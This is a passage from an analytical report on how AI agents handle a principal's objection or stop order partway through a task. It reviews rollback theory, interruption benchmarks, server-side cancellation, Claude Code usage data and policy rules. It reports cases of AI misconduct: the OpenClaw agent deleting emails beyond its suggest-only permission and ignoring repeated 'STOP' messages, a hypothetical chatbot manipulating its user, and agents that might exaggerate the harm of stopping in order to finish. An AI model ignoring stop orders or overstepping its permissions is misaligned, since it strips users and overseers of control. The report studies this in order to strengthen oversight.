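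| Irreversible | Nothing compensates for it, or doing so costs too much | Settling a payment, deleting the only copy of some data |

The name "idempotent" is a little misleading. Programmers normally use it for an action that has the same effect whether performed once or twice. Setting an alarm for seven o'clock is idempotent in that sense, but it still changes something. "Read-only" would be clearer. Even reading may matter to the person who objects, since someone who withdraws permission to look at her medical records is unlikely to think that an agent that read them has done nothing.

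The idea of compensation comes from databases. A database transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or have no effect. A long transaction can hold up others who need the same data. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of shorter ones, called a saga. The database system guarantees that it will either complete the whole sequence or run compensating transactions to make up for the part it has completed.

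Compensation can't always restore the original state, because other people can see and act on each step before the saga finishes. If a saga books the last seat on a train and later cancels the booking, someone else who wanted the seat may already have made other plans.

A saga can reach an acceptable state either by finishing its remaining steps or by undoing the completed ones, and so can the agent moving its principal's savings between banks. Either result may be acceptable for a database system, but a principal's objection is a reason to undo the completed steps.

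### Adaptation cost and earliest-conflict rollback

In Zhai and colleagues' theory, an agent that receives new instructions chooses how far back to go, which effects to compensate for, and how to continue. The *adaptation cost* of this choice is the cost of compensation plus the cost of the discarded work.

An agent is organising a company dinner. It searches for restaurants, drafts a guest list, emails the guests the date, books a restaurant with a £50 cancellation fee, and drafts a menu. The principal then decides that she wants a barbecue in the park instead. The email is still correct because the date hasn't changed, but the booking is no longer needed. Going back to just before the booking means paying the £50 fee and discarding the booking and the menu. Starting again from the beginning would also mean discarding the search and the guest list, and sending the guests a confusing retraction.

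Under Zhai and colleagues' rule, *earliest-conflict rollback*, the agent takes the more efficient option here. It looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions. It returns to the point just before that action, undoes or compensates for the later steps where it can, and makes a new plan. Zhai and colleagues prove that, under three assumptions, this is the most efficient point to return to.

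1. The work up to a given point fits the new instructions if and only if every compensable or irreversible action in it does.
2. Going further back never reduces the cost of compensation.
3. Going further back never reduces the amount of wasted work.

The proof is that going back less far would keep a conflicting action, and going back further could not lower the cost. This establishes that the rule's choice has the lowest cost, but not that it is the only choice with that cost, as Zhai and colleagues say, because the assumptions allow going back further to have the same cost.

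The first assumption can fail if a reversible action conflicts with the new instructions. For example, the agent might put the sales team on a draft guest list before the principal decides not to invite them, and the rule includes no check for that conflict. Zhai and colleagues reply that the language model can resolve such conflicts when it replans, which is plausible but is not part of the proof. They acknowledge that discounts for cancelling several things together would break the second assumption, as a travel company might refund a whole package but charge for cancelling the hotel alone.

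The proof also compares only points to return to, which leaves out the option of keeping some later actions and undoing others. Suppose the agent had emailed the guests the wrong date and then booked a photographer who is free on either day. The algorithm would cancel the photographer because the booking came after the email. A human assistant would just send a correction. So the rule is the best of the options Zhai and colleagues consider, but it may be worse than fixing only the mistake.

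The algorithm also handles the later steps in the order the agent took them, whereas sagas normally compensate in reverse. Reverse order is safer when one step depends on another, since deleting a folder may fail if the file inside it hasn't been deleted first. Even so, the rule discarded far fewer steps than restarting did in the StreamBench tests.

### Does the proposition say more than its definitions?

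Zhai and colleagues' central claim is that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". Their formal proposition covers actions that conflict with new instructions. Undoing an idempotent action has zero cost, and undoing a reversible one has the cost of its inverse. A compensable action has an unavoidable cost greater than zero. If the action is irreversible, the agent can't fully satisfy the new instructions. They argue that no algorithm can avoid the last two results, because the costs come from the actions and not from the agent's planning.

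According to the proof, each case "follows directly from the definitions". That is mostly true, so the proposition adds little to them. Where it does add something, it is too strong. The definition of a compensable action doesn't require compensation to cost anything, and some hotels let guests cancel for free. The definition of an irreversible action can include one that is merely too expensive to compensate for, so a principal who is willing to pay could still get what she now wants.

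Zhai and colleagues also assume that designers can know the class of an action before the agent starts. But an action is compensable only if compensation makes the result acceptable under the new instructions, which nobody knows at that point. For example, a second email can correct the date of a party, but it can't do much if the principal objects that the first one revealed a secret.

A corollary about the *reversibility ratio*, the share of an agent's tools that are idempotent or reversible, has a different problem. According to the corollary, if the ratio is ρ and the agent takes n steps, the expected number of actions with unavoidable costs is at least (1 − ρ)n. This would be true if the agent used all its tools equally often and every compensable or irreversible action conflicted with the new instructions. But suppose an agent has four tools, and only the one that makes payments is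 neither idempotent nor reversible. The corollary's minimum for twelve steps is three actions with unavoidable costs, but the agent may make only one payment, at the end.

The theory is still useful for designing tools and plans. It implies that companies should make bookings easy for agents to cancel, and that agents should leave irreversible steps as late as possible. An agent that drafts all its emails before sending any gives its principal longer to change her mind. This advice doesn't depend on the proposition, but following it may help her more than a better planner would.

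### Evidence and authority

In the off-switch game, a human's decision to stop the robot is evidence about what is good for her. In Zhai and colleagues' theory, an objection is a new specification, and cancelling is one kind of revision. Consent works differently, because an objection ends a permission even if the person objecting is mistaken.

Dougherty had to walk round Bethany's lawn even though he knew she was wrong about the gnome. A robot in the off-switch game with the same knowledge would cross the lawn, because its reason to defer disappears once it is sure it knows better, as the example with a 99 per cent confident robot suggests. This is worrying if agents come to know more than the people they work for, since they will then have less and less reason to stop when told. Patients can refuse treatment even though their doctors usually know more about medicine.

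One response is to include the human's wish to be obeyed in her utility. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user into asking for the opposite of what she wants, and then does the opposite of what she asks. She gets what she originally wanted, but if she simply wants the chatbot to obey her, this leaves her worse off than if it had shut down. Including the wish to be obeyed would give many agents a strong reason to stop, but they would still weigh it against other considerations, and a large enough predicted benefit to her could outweigh it.

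A better response is to make obedience a constraint. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises reward only among policies that obey every request to shut down and meet two other conditions. The agent then stops when the human asks, however confident it is. Soares and colleagues also want the agent to obey the shutdown button even if it thinks the programmers are wrong. Formal models can therefore treat an objection as binding, though these two don't specify what an agent may do between the objection and a safe stopping point.

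Treating an objection as a new specification goes wrong in that interval. If the principal says "stop" while the agent is organising her dinner, earliest-conflict rollback could have it cancel the restaurant booking, pay the £50 fee and email the guests, when she may only have wanted time to think. A broker whose client says stop may not reverse completed trades on his own initiative. The agent should likewise ask before compensating for anything it has done, unless waiting would do serious harm.

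The manager moving her customer records might tell the agent to stop even after hearing that stopping will cost £30,000, when the agent is certain that finishing would cost her only £10,000. If the loss would fall on her own company, she is entitled to make that mistake, and the agent should stop once the records are safe. If other people would bear much of the loss, as employees would if an agent stopped halfway through a payroll, the agent may have reason to do a little more before stopping. U is a single number that adds the principal's losses to everyone else's, so it can't distinguish these two cases.

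## Experiments and field observations of interrupted AI agents

Researchers have started to test how language models behave when someone interrupts them, which cannot be learned from a proof about where an agent should roll back to. In most of these experiments, the user interrupts to change the task rather than end it. Records of ordinary use cover a wider range of interruptions but contain less information about how the agent responded.

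### Changing a request partway

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a test called InterruptBench from 165 tasks on working copies of websites: a shop, the shop's back office, a discussion forum, a code-sharing service and a map. For each task, the language model Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote the original request to introduce a fault and wrote a follow-up message correcting it. The researchers checked the messages by hand. An agent starts work on the faulty request, and the message normally arrives 60 per cent of the way through, measured against an uninterrupted run.

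The messages are of three types. An addition supplies a missing detail, a revision corrects a wrong one, and a retraction drops one the user no longer wants. A shopper who asks for red running shoes and then says the colour doesn't matter has made a retraction, but she still wants the shoes and has not told the agent to stop. Abandoning a task would also leave nobody worse off, because the websites are copies made for testing.

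The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model completed correctly after the message arrived.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 | 54 | 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 41 | 39 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38 | 37 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30 | 26 | 30 |
| Qwen3 | 27 | 26 | 28 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22 | 18 | 19 |

Even the best model failed almost half the tasks, but the interruption may not have caused all of these failures. Zou and colleagues compared each run with one in which the agent received only the faulty request. They did not report how the agents did with the right request from the start, and some of the tasks may be too hard for these models even without an interruption. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

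The correction messages raised the number of revision tasks Claude Opus 4.5 completed from 4 to 89 out of 165. The retraction messages raised the number of retraction tasks it completed from 50 to 85. The 50 successes without a message are odd, because Zou and colleagues intended every message to be essential. Either some of the dropped details made no difference, or the automatic checks accepted some wrong answers.

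Zou and colleagues conclude that even capable agents often keep acting on outdated assumptions, though they don't count how often. In their example, a user asks how much longer it takes to walk than to drive to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. After the agent enters a starting point, the user adds that the journey begins at Randyland, elsewhere in the city. In the failed run, the agent leaves the old starting point in the form and reports times for the wrong route, while in the successful run it corrects the form and calculates the route again.

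An agent can therefore acknowledge a change and still act on the old request. The same could happen with a stop order, so a principal who gets the reply "understood" should still check whether the agent has stopped. A short wait may be enough to tell, because success rates in InterruptBench rose quickly over the first ten or so actions after the message and then levelled off, and agents that had not adapted by then seldom did.

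Zou and colleagues also sent the message at four different points in the run. The timing matters because an agent that has done more work usually has more to undo. They concluded that large models do better with late interruptions and smaller ones do worse. But their table gives Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 identical results at three of the four points, on all five websites. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so the conclusion can't be relied on until someone has checked the figures.

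In another test, the agents received up to three messages in one run. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 5 per cent of the tasks with no messages and 42 per cent with three, mainly because each message contained information that it needed. DeepSeek-V3.1 fell from 21.2 per cent with two messages to 20.6 per cent with three. Although the difference is only one task, Zou and colleagues treat it as an instructive failure to combine new information with old.

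### Discarding less work

Zhai and colleagues tested earliest-conflict rollback on StreamBench, a set of three simulated jobs of 12 to 15 steps each. The agent plans an event, arranges a trip, or writes and publishes a report, with no real emails, bookings or payments. In the main experiment, DeepSeek-V3 did these jobs 1,008 times, 144 times for each of seven ways of responding to a change. Another copy of DeepSeek graded the results from 1 to 5, based on both what the agent did and what it reported.

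| Response to the change | Average quality | Quality after a cancellation | Wasted steps per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent knew about it from the start | 3.79 | 4.94 | 0 | 77,100 |
| Earliest-conflict rollback | 3.07 | 2.94 | 0.78 | 136,800 |
| Full restart | 3.17 | 3.46 | 11.41 | 116,600 |
| Carry on with the new instructions | 2.78 | 2.80 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 2.06 | 0 | 110,000 |

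Rollback and a full restart produced work of about the same average quality, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. Rollback saved completed work, and the restart wasted 14.6 times as many steps. However, rollback used about 17 per cent more tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, so it did not save computing.

The figure of 14.6 depends heavily on the design of the test. The change always came immediately after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action and was written to contradict it. In the event job, for instance, the agent has just sent a proposal for an indoor dinner when the user asks for an outdoor barbecue. The earliest conflicting step is then the agent's last one, so the rule can hardly discard more than one step. The measure of waste is also unclear. In the run that Zhai and colleagues describe in detail, restarting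 discarded nine earlier steps but was counted as wasting 17, so the total seems to include some steps taken after the restart.

The advantage also depended on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, rollback scored 2.07, about the same as ignoring the user's change (2.08), while a full restart scored 2.48. Zhai and colleagues suggest that rollback helps only if the model can make a sensible new plan afterwards.

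"Cancellation" in StreamBench means that the user drops one requirement and still wants the rest of the job. Rollback did better when the user added a requirement (3.60) or changed the order of the work (3.11) than when the user cancelled one, so the results don't support Zhai and colleagues' claim that cancellation is the easiest kind of change for every method. An agent that knew about the cancellation from the start scored almost full marks, so most of the loss came from learning about it late. The agent that restarted from scratch lost less, perhaps because nothing from the cancelled part remained in its plan.

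The main experiment provides little evidence about irreversible actions, because the change normally came before the agent had paid for or published anything. Zhai and colleagues also tested later changes, including some that arrived after every compensable and irreversible step, but they used a scripted stand-in for the language model. For the latest changes, all the methods had nearly the same quality, between 2.89 and 3.11. This fits their claim that no planner can retrieve a settled payment. It doesn't show whether a real model would notice that the payment had settled, tell the user, or make things worse by trying to reverse it.

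### Output that arrives after a stop

Even when an agent has dropped its old plan, the computers that run its language model may still be working on that plan. Zhang measured this on vLLM, a widely used program for running language models on servers. Across 18 trials, the application received a total of 170 more tokens after the server received an order to abort the request, or about nine per trial. The server had already queued this text for delivery, and cancelling the request did not empty the queue.

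Nine tokens are only a few words, but they could complete a command. If an agent's software carries out whatever instructions the model sends, it might delete a file after the user has said stop. Zhang did not test for this. Work already under way on the graphics processors can also delay the new plan. In one test with a long prompt, the server took 3.2 seconds to reach a point where it could close the old work.

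Zhang's solution, RETIRE, gives each plan a version number and attaches that number to everything the server does for the plan. A change of plan goes through five stages.

1. The server moves to the next version number. From then on, it rejects any text or stored result that carries the old number, even if the text is already in the queue.
2. It stops starting work for the old plan, and ends what is under way at the next safe point.
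3. It works out which stored results the two plans share and checks that the old work can no longer alter them.
4. It starts the new plan from those results.
5. It frees the memory that only the old plan used, while the new plan runs.

The server revokes the old plan's authority before stopping its computation, because stopping takes seconds and the plan could otherwise keep affecting the user during that time.

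In Zhang's tests, no text from an old plan reached the application under RETIRE. The first token of the new plan arrived a median of 17.1 per cent sooner than with an ordinary abort and restart, after 951 milliseconds instead of 1,127. Most of that improvement came from reusing stored results, and the rest from closing the old work faster. When nobody interrupted, the extra checks slowed text generation by about 1 per cent.

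The differences were much larger when interruptions came in quick succession. Zhang had a month of records from a coding agent, in which a new task followed an abort within an hour 751 times. The researchers replayed the timing of the busiest two minutes, which had 24 interruptions, using artificial prompts instead of the originals. The ordinary server delivered 40,499 tokens from abandoned plans, and only three of the nine final plans produced any output. RETIRE delivered no tokens from abandoned plans, and all nine final plans made progress.

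In all of these tests, a new plan replaced the old one. Zhang's scheme also allows cancellation without a replacement plan, but the paper reports no test of this, and the 751 recorded cases exclude anyone who stopped the agent and did not continue. RETIRE also controls only what happens on the server. The software that runs the agent must handle payments and other outside actions.

### Stop orders when stopping does harm

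A limited search found no experiment in which a principal simply tells an agent to stop and stopping does harm. In the closest study, *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026), models were told to stop when they were partway through a task that was harmless to abandon. Some usually stopped, while others finished the task first.

A better experiment would include two versions of each task. In one, the agent could stop immediately without harm. In the other, it would need a few more steps to reach a safe stopping point, for example because it had withdrawn savings from one bank but not yet deposited them in another. An agent that carried on in both versions would be ignoring the order to stop. The second version alone might not reveal this, because a careful agent would also continue for a few steps. If an agent halted immediately in both versions, it would be ignoring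 the harm.

The researchers would have to decide beforehand which steps count as winding up. They could then count any steps beyond those and check whether the agent told the principal what stopping would cost. Simulated tools would be enough, provided the model could not detect that the money was fake.

### How often people interrupt a coding agent

The largest set of observations comes from Anthropic, which sells AI agents. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses the use of Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software, between late 2025 and early 2026. It measures the share of turns that users interrupted. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. People who had used Claude Code about ten times interrupted 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9 per cent.

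Experienced users also gave the agent more freedom. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned off these approval requests completely in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people with 750 sessions in over 40 per cent. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each step before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would require more corrections under either approach.

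The change can delay a user's objection, which the interruption rates don't measure. Refusing to approve a step prevents it, but a user who interrupts may do so after the agent has already taken several steps. This hardly matters in a typical turn, which lasts about 45 seconds, but an agent can do a great deal in a long one. By January 2026, about one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, nearly double the figure from the previous autumn.

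Anthropic also used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 per cent, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, much as in InterruptBench. Only 5 per cent came from a change in what the user wanted. In 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, in 7 per cent the user had received enough help, and in another 7 per cent the user wanted to take the next step personally. In these last three groups, 31 per cent of the total, the user may often have just wanted the agent to stop. If so, the existing benchmarks leave out a common kind of interruption.

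Claude Code also pauses on its own to ask questions. Anthropic gives no overall rate in its main text, but reports that the agent stops to ask more often than people interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason, at 35 per cent of pauses, was to offer a choice between approaches. In 11 per cent, the agent asked for approval before acting. Those pauses are especially useful because the principal can refuse before the action has changed anything. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

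A separate sample covered nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models. About 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared to be irreversible. The example given is an email to a customer, which Zhai and colleagues would call compensable, so the percentage depends on the definition. It is also a share of actions, not tasks, and a task with several hundred actions could easily include an irreversible one. A single wrong payment may also matter more than hundreds of harmless file searches.

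All of this comes from one company's records of its own products. Almost all Claude Code users are writing software, which they can test and usually restore to an earlier version, so they can let an agent run and interrupt it late. Someone whose agent handles medical bookings or legal filings may not be able to wait that long. Claude also did the sorting, and Anthropic's privacy rules prevented staff from checking its work against the underlying conversations. The biggest gap in the evidence on what happens after an objection is that Anthropic published no figures on how quickly the agent stopped or what state it left the work in.

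### The OpenClaw inbox

Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described an agent that did not stop when she told it to. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent. It ran on a Mac mini and took her instructions by text message. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes her posts and describes the screenshot she published.

Yue said she asked OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the record of a conversation to fit the amount of text the model can handle. By her account, compaction removed her instruction to wait, and OpenClaw then began to delete her emails.

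The screenshot shows that at 6.00 pm Yue asked what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6.01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6.02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6.03. The agent kept issuing commands, one with a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb".

Almost everything known about the case comes from Yue. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) is based on one Business Insider report. According to the entry, the agent "attempted" to delete emails and Yue reportedly had to terminate it from the Mac mini. Neither source gives the number of emails lost. The commands in the screenshot refer to putting messages in the trash, so she may have been able to recover some of them.

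Yue's explanation accounts for the start of the deletions better than for their continuation. Compaction could have removed an instruction she gave earlier, but she sent "Stop don't do anything" while the agent was already at work. Perhaps her messages waited in a queue until the agent had finished its current round of commands, or perhaps the model received them and carried on. Which of these happened is unclear from the published account. The software around the model needs improvement if the messages were queued, but if the model read them and continued, it needs different training or an external means of stopping it.

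Yue could not withdraw permission to delete her emails, because she had only ever allowed the agent to make suggestions. At 6.02 she withdrew permission for it to do anything at all. Her words would have satisfied even the Georgia test for patients. The agent had nothing it needed to finish first, since a half-sorted inbox is safe to leave, and every further minute it ran added to the damage.

This makes the case easier to judge than an interrupted bank transfer. It also suggests that a principal needs a way to stop an agent even when the agent does not read her messages. If the program that deleted the emails had checked before each command that it still had permission, as Zhang's server checks version numbers, Yue could have cancelled that permission from her phone.

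## What an AI agent owes a principal who objects partway

The OpenClaw agent could have left Summer Yue's inbox half sorted without harming anyone. But an agent may be told to stop partway through something that is dangerous to leave half finished. Engineers and legislators already have rules for stopping machines, cars and some AI systems in that position.

### Rules already in writing

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". This requirement appears in the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes amendments up to July 2026.

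Article 14 does not define a safe state, limit how long the system may take to reach one, or say whose safety comes first if stopping protects one person but endangers another. It gives the power to stop the system to the people assigned to oversee it, who may not be the people it affects. The article is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so an agent that only moves a firm's payroll records may well not count as high-risk.

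Engineers have been more exact about what stopping means. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop, and Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains them for a robot arm.

- Category 0 cuts the power immediately. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the arm slows down along its path, and cuts it once the arm is still.
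- Category 2 is also a controlled stop, but leaves the power on afterwards. wenglor's *Stop Category*, a sensor maker's guide, warns against using it in an emergency.

A controlled stop relies on the control system to carry it out. Universal Robots uses category 0 when the fault is in the safety-related parts of that system, because an arm that swings off its path may be less dangerous than one with an untrustworthy controller. Likewise, if a principal tells an AI agent to stop because she thinks the agent itself has gone wrong, the agent is the wrong party to wind up the task. The choice of stop depends on a risk assessment and on what the machine has to do, according to Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1*, so engineers can settle it before anyone switches the machine on.

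Cutting the power would be a poor way to stop a car on a motorway. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's help. In the copy published by MarkLines, the driver can override the system at any time, and the system must be able to stop the car if she doesn't respond properly when it hands back control. Engineers call this a minimal-risk manoeuvre, a stop designed to endanger traffic as little as possible. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021) lists amendments, in force since January 2023, that added provisions on these manoeuvres and raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h.

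A principal who stops an AI agent may not be able to take over as easily as a driver who overrides a car's automated driving system and has the steering wheel in front of her. The principal may not know which steps the agent has finished, or may not have the passwords she needs to do the rest.

### What the developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules that they train their models to follow, and both admit that the models don't always do so. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that if Anthropic tells a Claude model to pause or stop, the model should comply and express any disagreement openly instead of ignoring the order. This is partly because stopping or pausing, the "null action", is "rarely going to be harmful".

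Askell and colleagues also compare Claude to a surgeon with doubts about an operation, who should decline to begin rather than stop partway through. Claude should likewise raise its concerns before starting a task, because an incomplete action can do more harm than either finishing or never starting.

The passage that warns against stopping is about an agent that has doubts of its own, while the one that treats the "null action" as nearly harmless is about an order from Anthropic, so the two need not conflict. Neither covers what an agent should do when a customer says stop and doing nothing would be harmful. Askell and colleagues add that if an appropriate principal tries to stop an ongoing action, Claude must not use illegitimate means such as lying or sabotage to prevent this. An agent that followed this rule could not exaggerate the harm of stopping, but it might still take ten minutes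 to wrap up.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) deals with stop requests mainly through preparation. The agent and the user agree on a scope, which covers what the agent may do, what side effects are acceptable and when it must pause. The agent must make sure that any agents it delegates work to also obey stop requests. When it plans an irreversible step, it should prepare for an abrupt shutdown, for example by backing up data or writing down how to reverse what it has done. OpenAI revised these rules in August 2026, but its description of the changes in *Model Release Notes* (2026) doesn't mention stop requests.

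Every scope must also include a shutdown timer. When it runs out, the agent stops acting until the user confirms a new scope. This sensibly limits an agent that nobody is watching, but it can also stop the agent at a bad moment. OpenAI allows no exception for actions outside the scope that seem to be in the user's interest. Whoever sets the timer should therefore make sure it can't run out when stopping would be dangerous.

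### The payroll case

A firm with forty employees asks an AI agent to move its payroll to a new provider. The owner writes "stop" at 4:30 p.m. on the day before payday, after the agent has closed the account with the old provider but before it has set up the new one.

The bank needs its instructions by five o'clock to pay the wages tomorrow. The old provider would reopen the account within a few minutes for £100, and the pay run would go ahead as usual. Setting up the new account would take twenty minutes and commit the firm to a year's contract.

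The agent should pause and tell the owner all this. She has just written, so she is probably still at her screen and can decide in one message whether to use the old provider, use the new one or pay the wages late. The hard question is what the agent may do if she has not replied as five o'clock approaches.

| Answer | Wages due tomorrow | Wages due in three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once, whatever the cost | Does nothing more | Does nothing more |
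| Go to the nearest safe stopping point and report | Reopens the old account | Reopens the old account |
| Continue only as far as needed to prevent serious harm | Reopens the old account | Leaves the account closed and waits |
| Follow a stopping plan agreed before the start | Does what the owner agreed to | Does what the owner agreed to |

### Stop at once, whatever the cost

This answer is original to this report, because neither developer goes this far. Soares and colleagues come close with their shutdown button, but they don't specify what shutting down involves.

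If an agent must do nothing but message its owner once she objects, she can tell whether it has obeyed, which is the rule's great advantage. If the agent may carry on for a good reason, she has to assess that reason, and most of what she knows about it comes from the agent. *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's post introducing the document, acknowledges that fixed rules make a model's behaviour more predictable and easier to test, although a model may apply them badly in situations nobody foresaw.

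The owner may also know something the agent doesn't. Perhaps she has just learned that the new provider is a fraud, or has noticed a stranger's bank details in the list of staff. Anything more the agent does could then make matters worse.

The obvious objection is that forty people who have done nothing wrong will not be paid, and that the agent put them in this position when it closed the account. A defender can reply that the agent can still warn the owner about the deadline, and she can ring the old provider herself. That is a good reply unless she isn't reading her messages, for example because she wrote "stop" at a departure gate and then switched off her phone.

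### Go to the nearest safe stopping point and report

The AI Act takes this approach for high-risk systems, as does the category 1 stop for machines. Medical Protection similarly advises doctors to stop as soon as it is safe. None of these was designed for payroll, but the same approach is easy to apply there.

It also fits what people usually mean when they say "stop". A passenger who shouts "stop" at a taxi driver on a motorway wants him to pull over, not to brake in the middle lane. The owner may not know that the old account is closed, and if she did, she would probably want her staff to be paid.

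However, there may be more than one safe stopping point. The payroll would also be safe if the agent finished setting up the new account, so an agent inclined to finish could describe finishing as the nearest safe stopping point. Defenders can add a rule that when two states are both safe, the agent should choose the one that leaves the principal freer to decide what happens next. Here the agent should reopen the old account, because that costs £100 and still lets the owner switch providers next month, while the new contract would bind her for a year.

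That rule deals with the payroll case but still allows some unwanted tidying up. If payday is three weeks away, the agent would spend £100 on a problem the owner has plenty of time to think about. She might prefer to find a third provider.

### Continue only as far as needed to prevent serious harm

On this view, the agent needs a stronger reason to do anything at all after the owner says stop. The Supreme Court of Canada and the Council of Europe apply a similar rule to patients. Extending it to AI agents is an interpretation, which in effect applies the necessity account of the balloon flight to software.

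Late wages can cause an employee without savings to miss a rent payment. At least one of the forty employees is probably in that position, so the agent may reopen the old account. It may not copy the remaining records or correct a tax code that it noticed was wrong. This answer is attractive because the agent does very little without permission and must justify what it does with facts the owner can check later, such as the bank's deadline.

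An agent can interpret "serious harm" too broadly. It might reason that the new provider is cheaper, that the firm will lose money if it doesn't switch, and that firms that lose money lay people off. Askell and colleagues warn about this kind of reasoning, in which a series of plausible steps leads to a conclusion that would be harmful to act on. A defender could narrow the rule to harm that the agent has direct evidence for and that will happen before anyone with authority can act. The rule would then cover tomorrow's wages but not the imagined layoffs, though the agent would still have to decide which harms qualify.

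### Follow a stopping plan agreed before the start

Among the developers' rules, OpenAI's agreed scope comes closest to an advance agreement about stopping. It covers when the agent must pause, but OpenAI doesn't ask the agent and user to agree on what happens if a stop order arrives when stopping would be harmful. That part is this report's own proposal, although surgeons can do something similar before awake brain surgery by asking the patient what she would want if she couldn't go on.

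Before closing the account, the agent could have asked the owner, "If you tell me to stop before the new account is running, I'll reopen the old one, which costs £100. Is that all right?" She would then have made the decision herself, with time to think, and the agent would only have had to carry it out.

The agent should use the plan to interpret a bare "stop", but the plan shouldn't bind the owner, who might change her mind about it too. It would be odd if the plan bound her more tightly than a consent form binds a patient. If she writes "stop, and leave the old account closed", that instruction replaces the plan. OpenAI's rules lead to the same result, because a later instruction supersedes an earlier one from the same person.

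Stopping plans also have a practical weakness, because people approve things without reading them. OpenAI warns that if an agent keeps asking for trivial confirmations, its user may learn to agree to everything. The agent should therefore ask for a stopping plan only when stopping would do harm.

An agent can also lose access to a plan. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT cuts older material from very long conversations, perhaps without the user knowing, and Yue blamed something similar when her agent lost her instruction to wait. OpenAI recommends keeping the agreed scope in a structured record that the platform can enforce, with fields for the permitted tools, the maximum cost and the latest time. The stopping plan should go in the same record.

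An agreed plan seems the best of the four answers where one exists, but it cannot cover everything. The old provider might refuse to reopen the account, for example. When the plan doesn't cover what has happened and nobody replies, the agent should do only what prevents serious harm, because it is then acting on its own judgement.

### Who judges whether stopping is too costly?

Even an agent with a plan has to judge some facts for itself, and it can get them wrong. It might believe that the bank's deadline is five o'clock when it is seven. Or it might assume the old account has closed when the provider has only scheduled it to close at the end of the month, so there is nothing to reopen.

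People also wrongly believe at times that stopping would do serious harm, but a widely used model can make that mistake in many places. A surgeon who is wrong as often as the model affects only his own patients. If firms send a model 10,000 stop orders a month and it makes this mistake in 1 per cent of cases, it will carry on without justification a hundred times a month.

If developers rewarded the agent for completing tasks, it may also err towards finishing. Even without lying, it might look carefully for damage from stopping but hardly consider damage from continuing.

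The owner would find it hard to tell at twenty to five whether the agent is right about the bank. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to remain aware that they may rely too much on its output. That awareness is useful, but it won't help her judge this particular claim.

The agent can help by giving the owner evidence she can check independently, such as the bank's published deadline and the old provider's phone number. Limiting what the agent can do is more effective. When the owner writes "stop", software outside the model could immediately remove most of the agent's permissions, leaving it able only to message her and reopen the old account. The agent then could not sign the new contract, even if it had concluded that the contract was essential.

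When a machine makes a category 1 stop, as wenglor describes it, its power goes off after a delay, once it is in a safe state. The payroll software could similarly give the agent ten minutes to wind up and then remove its remaining access. A limit that is too short might cut the agent off while it is reopening the account, so whoever sets it needs to know how long the agreed steps take.

The owner also needs a way to cut off the agent completely, like a category 0 stop, if she thinks it is malfunctioning. If she uses it, she may have to accept that wages will be late or call the old provider herself.

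### Does the surgeon comparison survive?

When a patient says stop, we still let the surgeon close an open artery. We trust the surgeon to do this partly because surgeons are trained and liable for what they do, and because other people can see the patient. The comparison with surgery is therefore not enough to show that an agent should be able to close whatever it has opened after its principal objects.

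Surgeons close many arteries under supervision before anyone relies on their judgement, whereas an AI agent may have processed a great deal of text about payroll but never had to stop a transfer halfway. Developers could have the agent practise on simulated transfers.

A surgeon who falsely claims that stopping would be dangerous so that he can finish an operation may be sued or lose his licence. An AI agent that does the same has no licence to lose, and its developer or operator will probably face consequences only if somebody finds out.

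A nurse and an anaesthetist can also see the open artery, and either can contradict the surgeon. Perhaps only the agent is looking at the payroll accounts. But software can record every command and the time it was sent, whereas a surgeon writes his own notes afterwards, so an investigator could reconstruct the agent's last half hour much more precisely than an operation. These records make it easier to find out later whether the agent was right, though they don't help the owner before five o'clock.

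Unlike a patient, who can't close her own artery, the owner can often take over from the agent. The agent has less reason to continue if a phone call from the owner would work just as well.

Askell and colleagues use the comparison to argue that an agent should raise doubts before it begins. That advice still holds, because letting an agent voice doubts requires little trust in it. The comparison is a much weaker argument for letting an agent continue after its principal objects. It works best for a few familiar steps that the principal could have approved in advance, such as reopening an account.

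### Four variations

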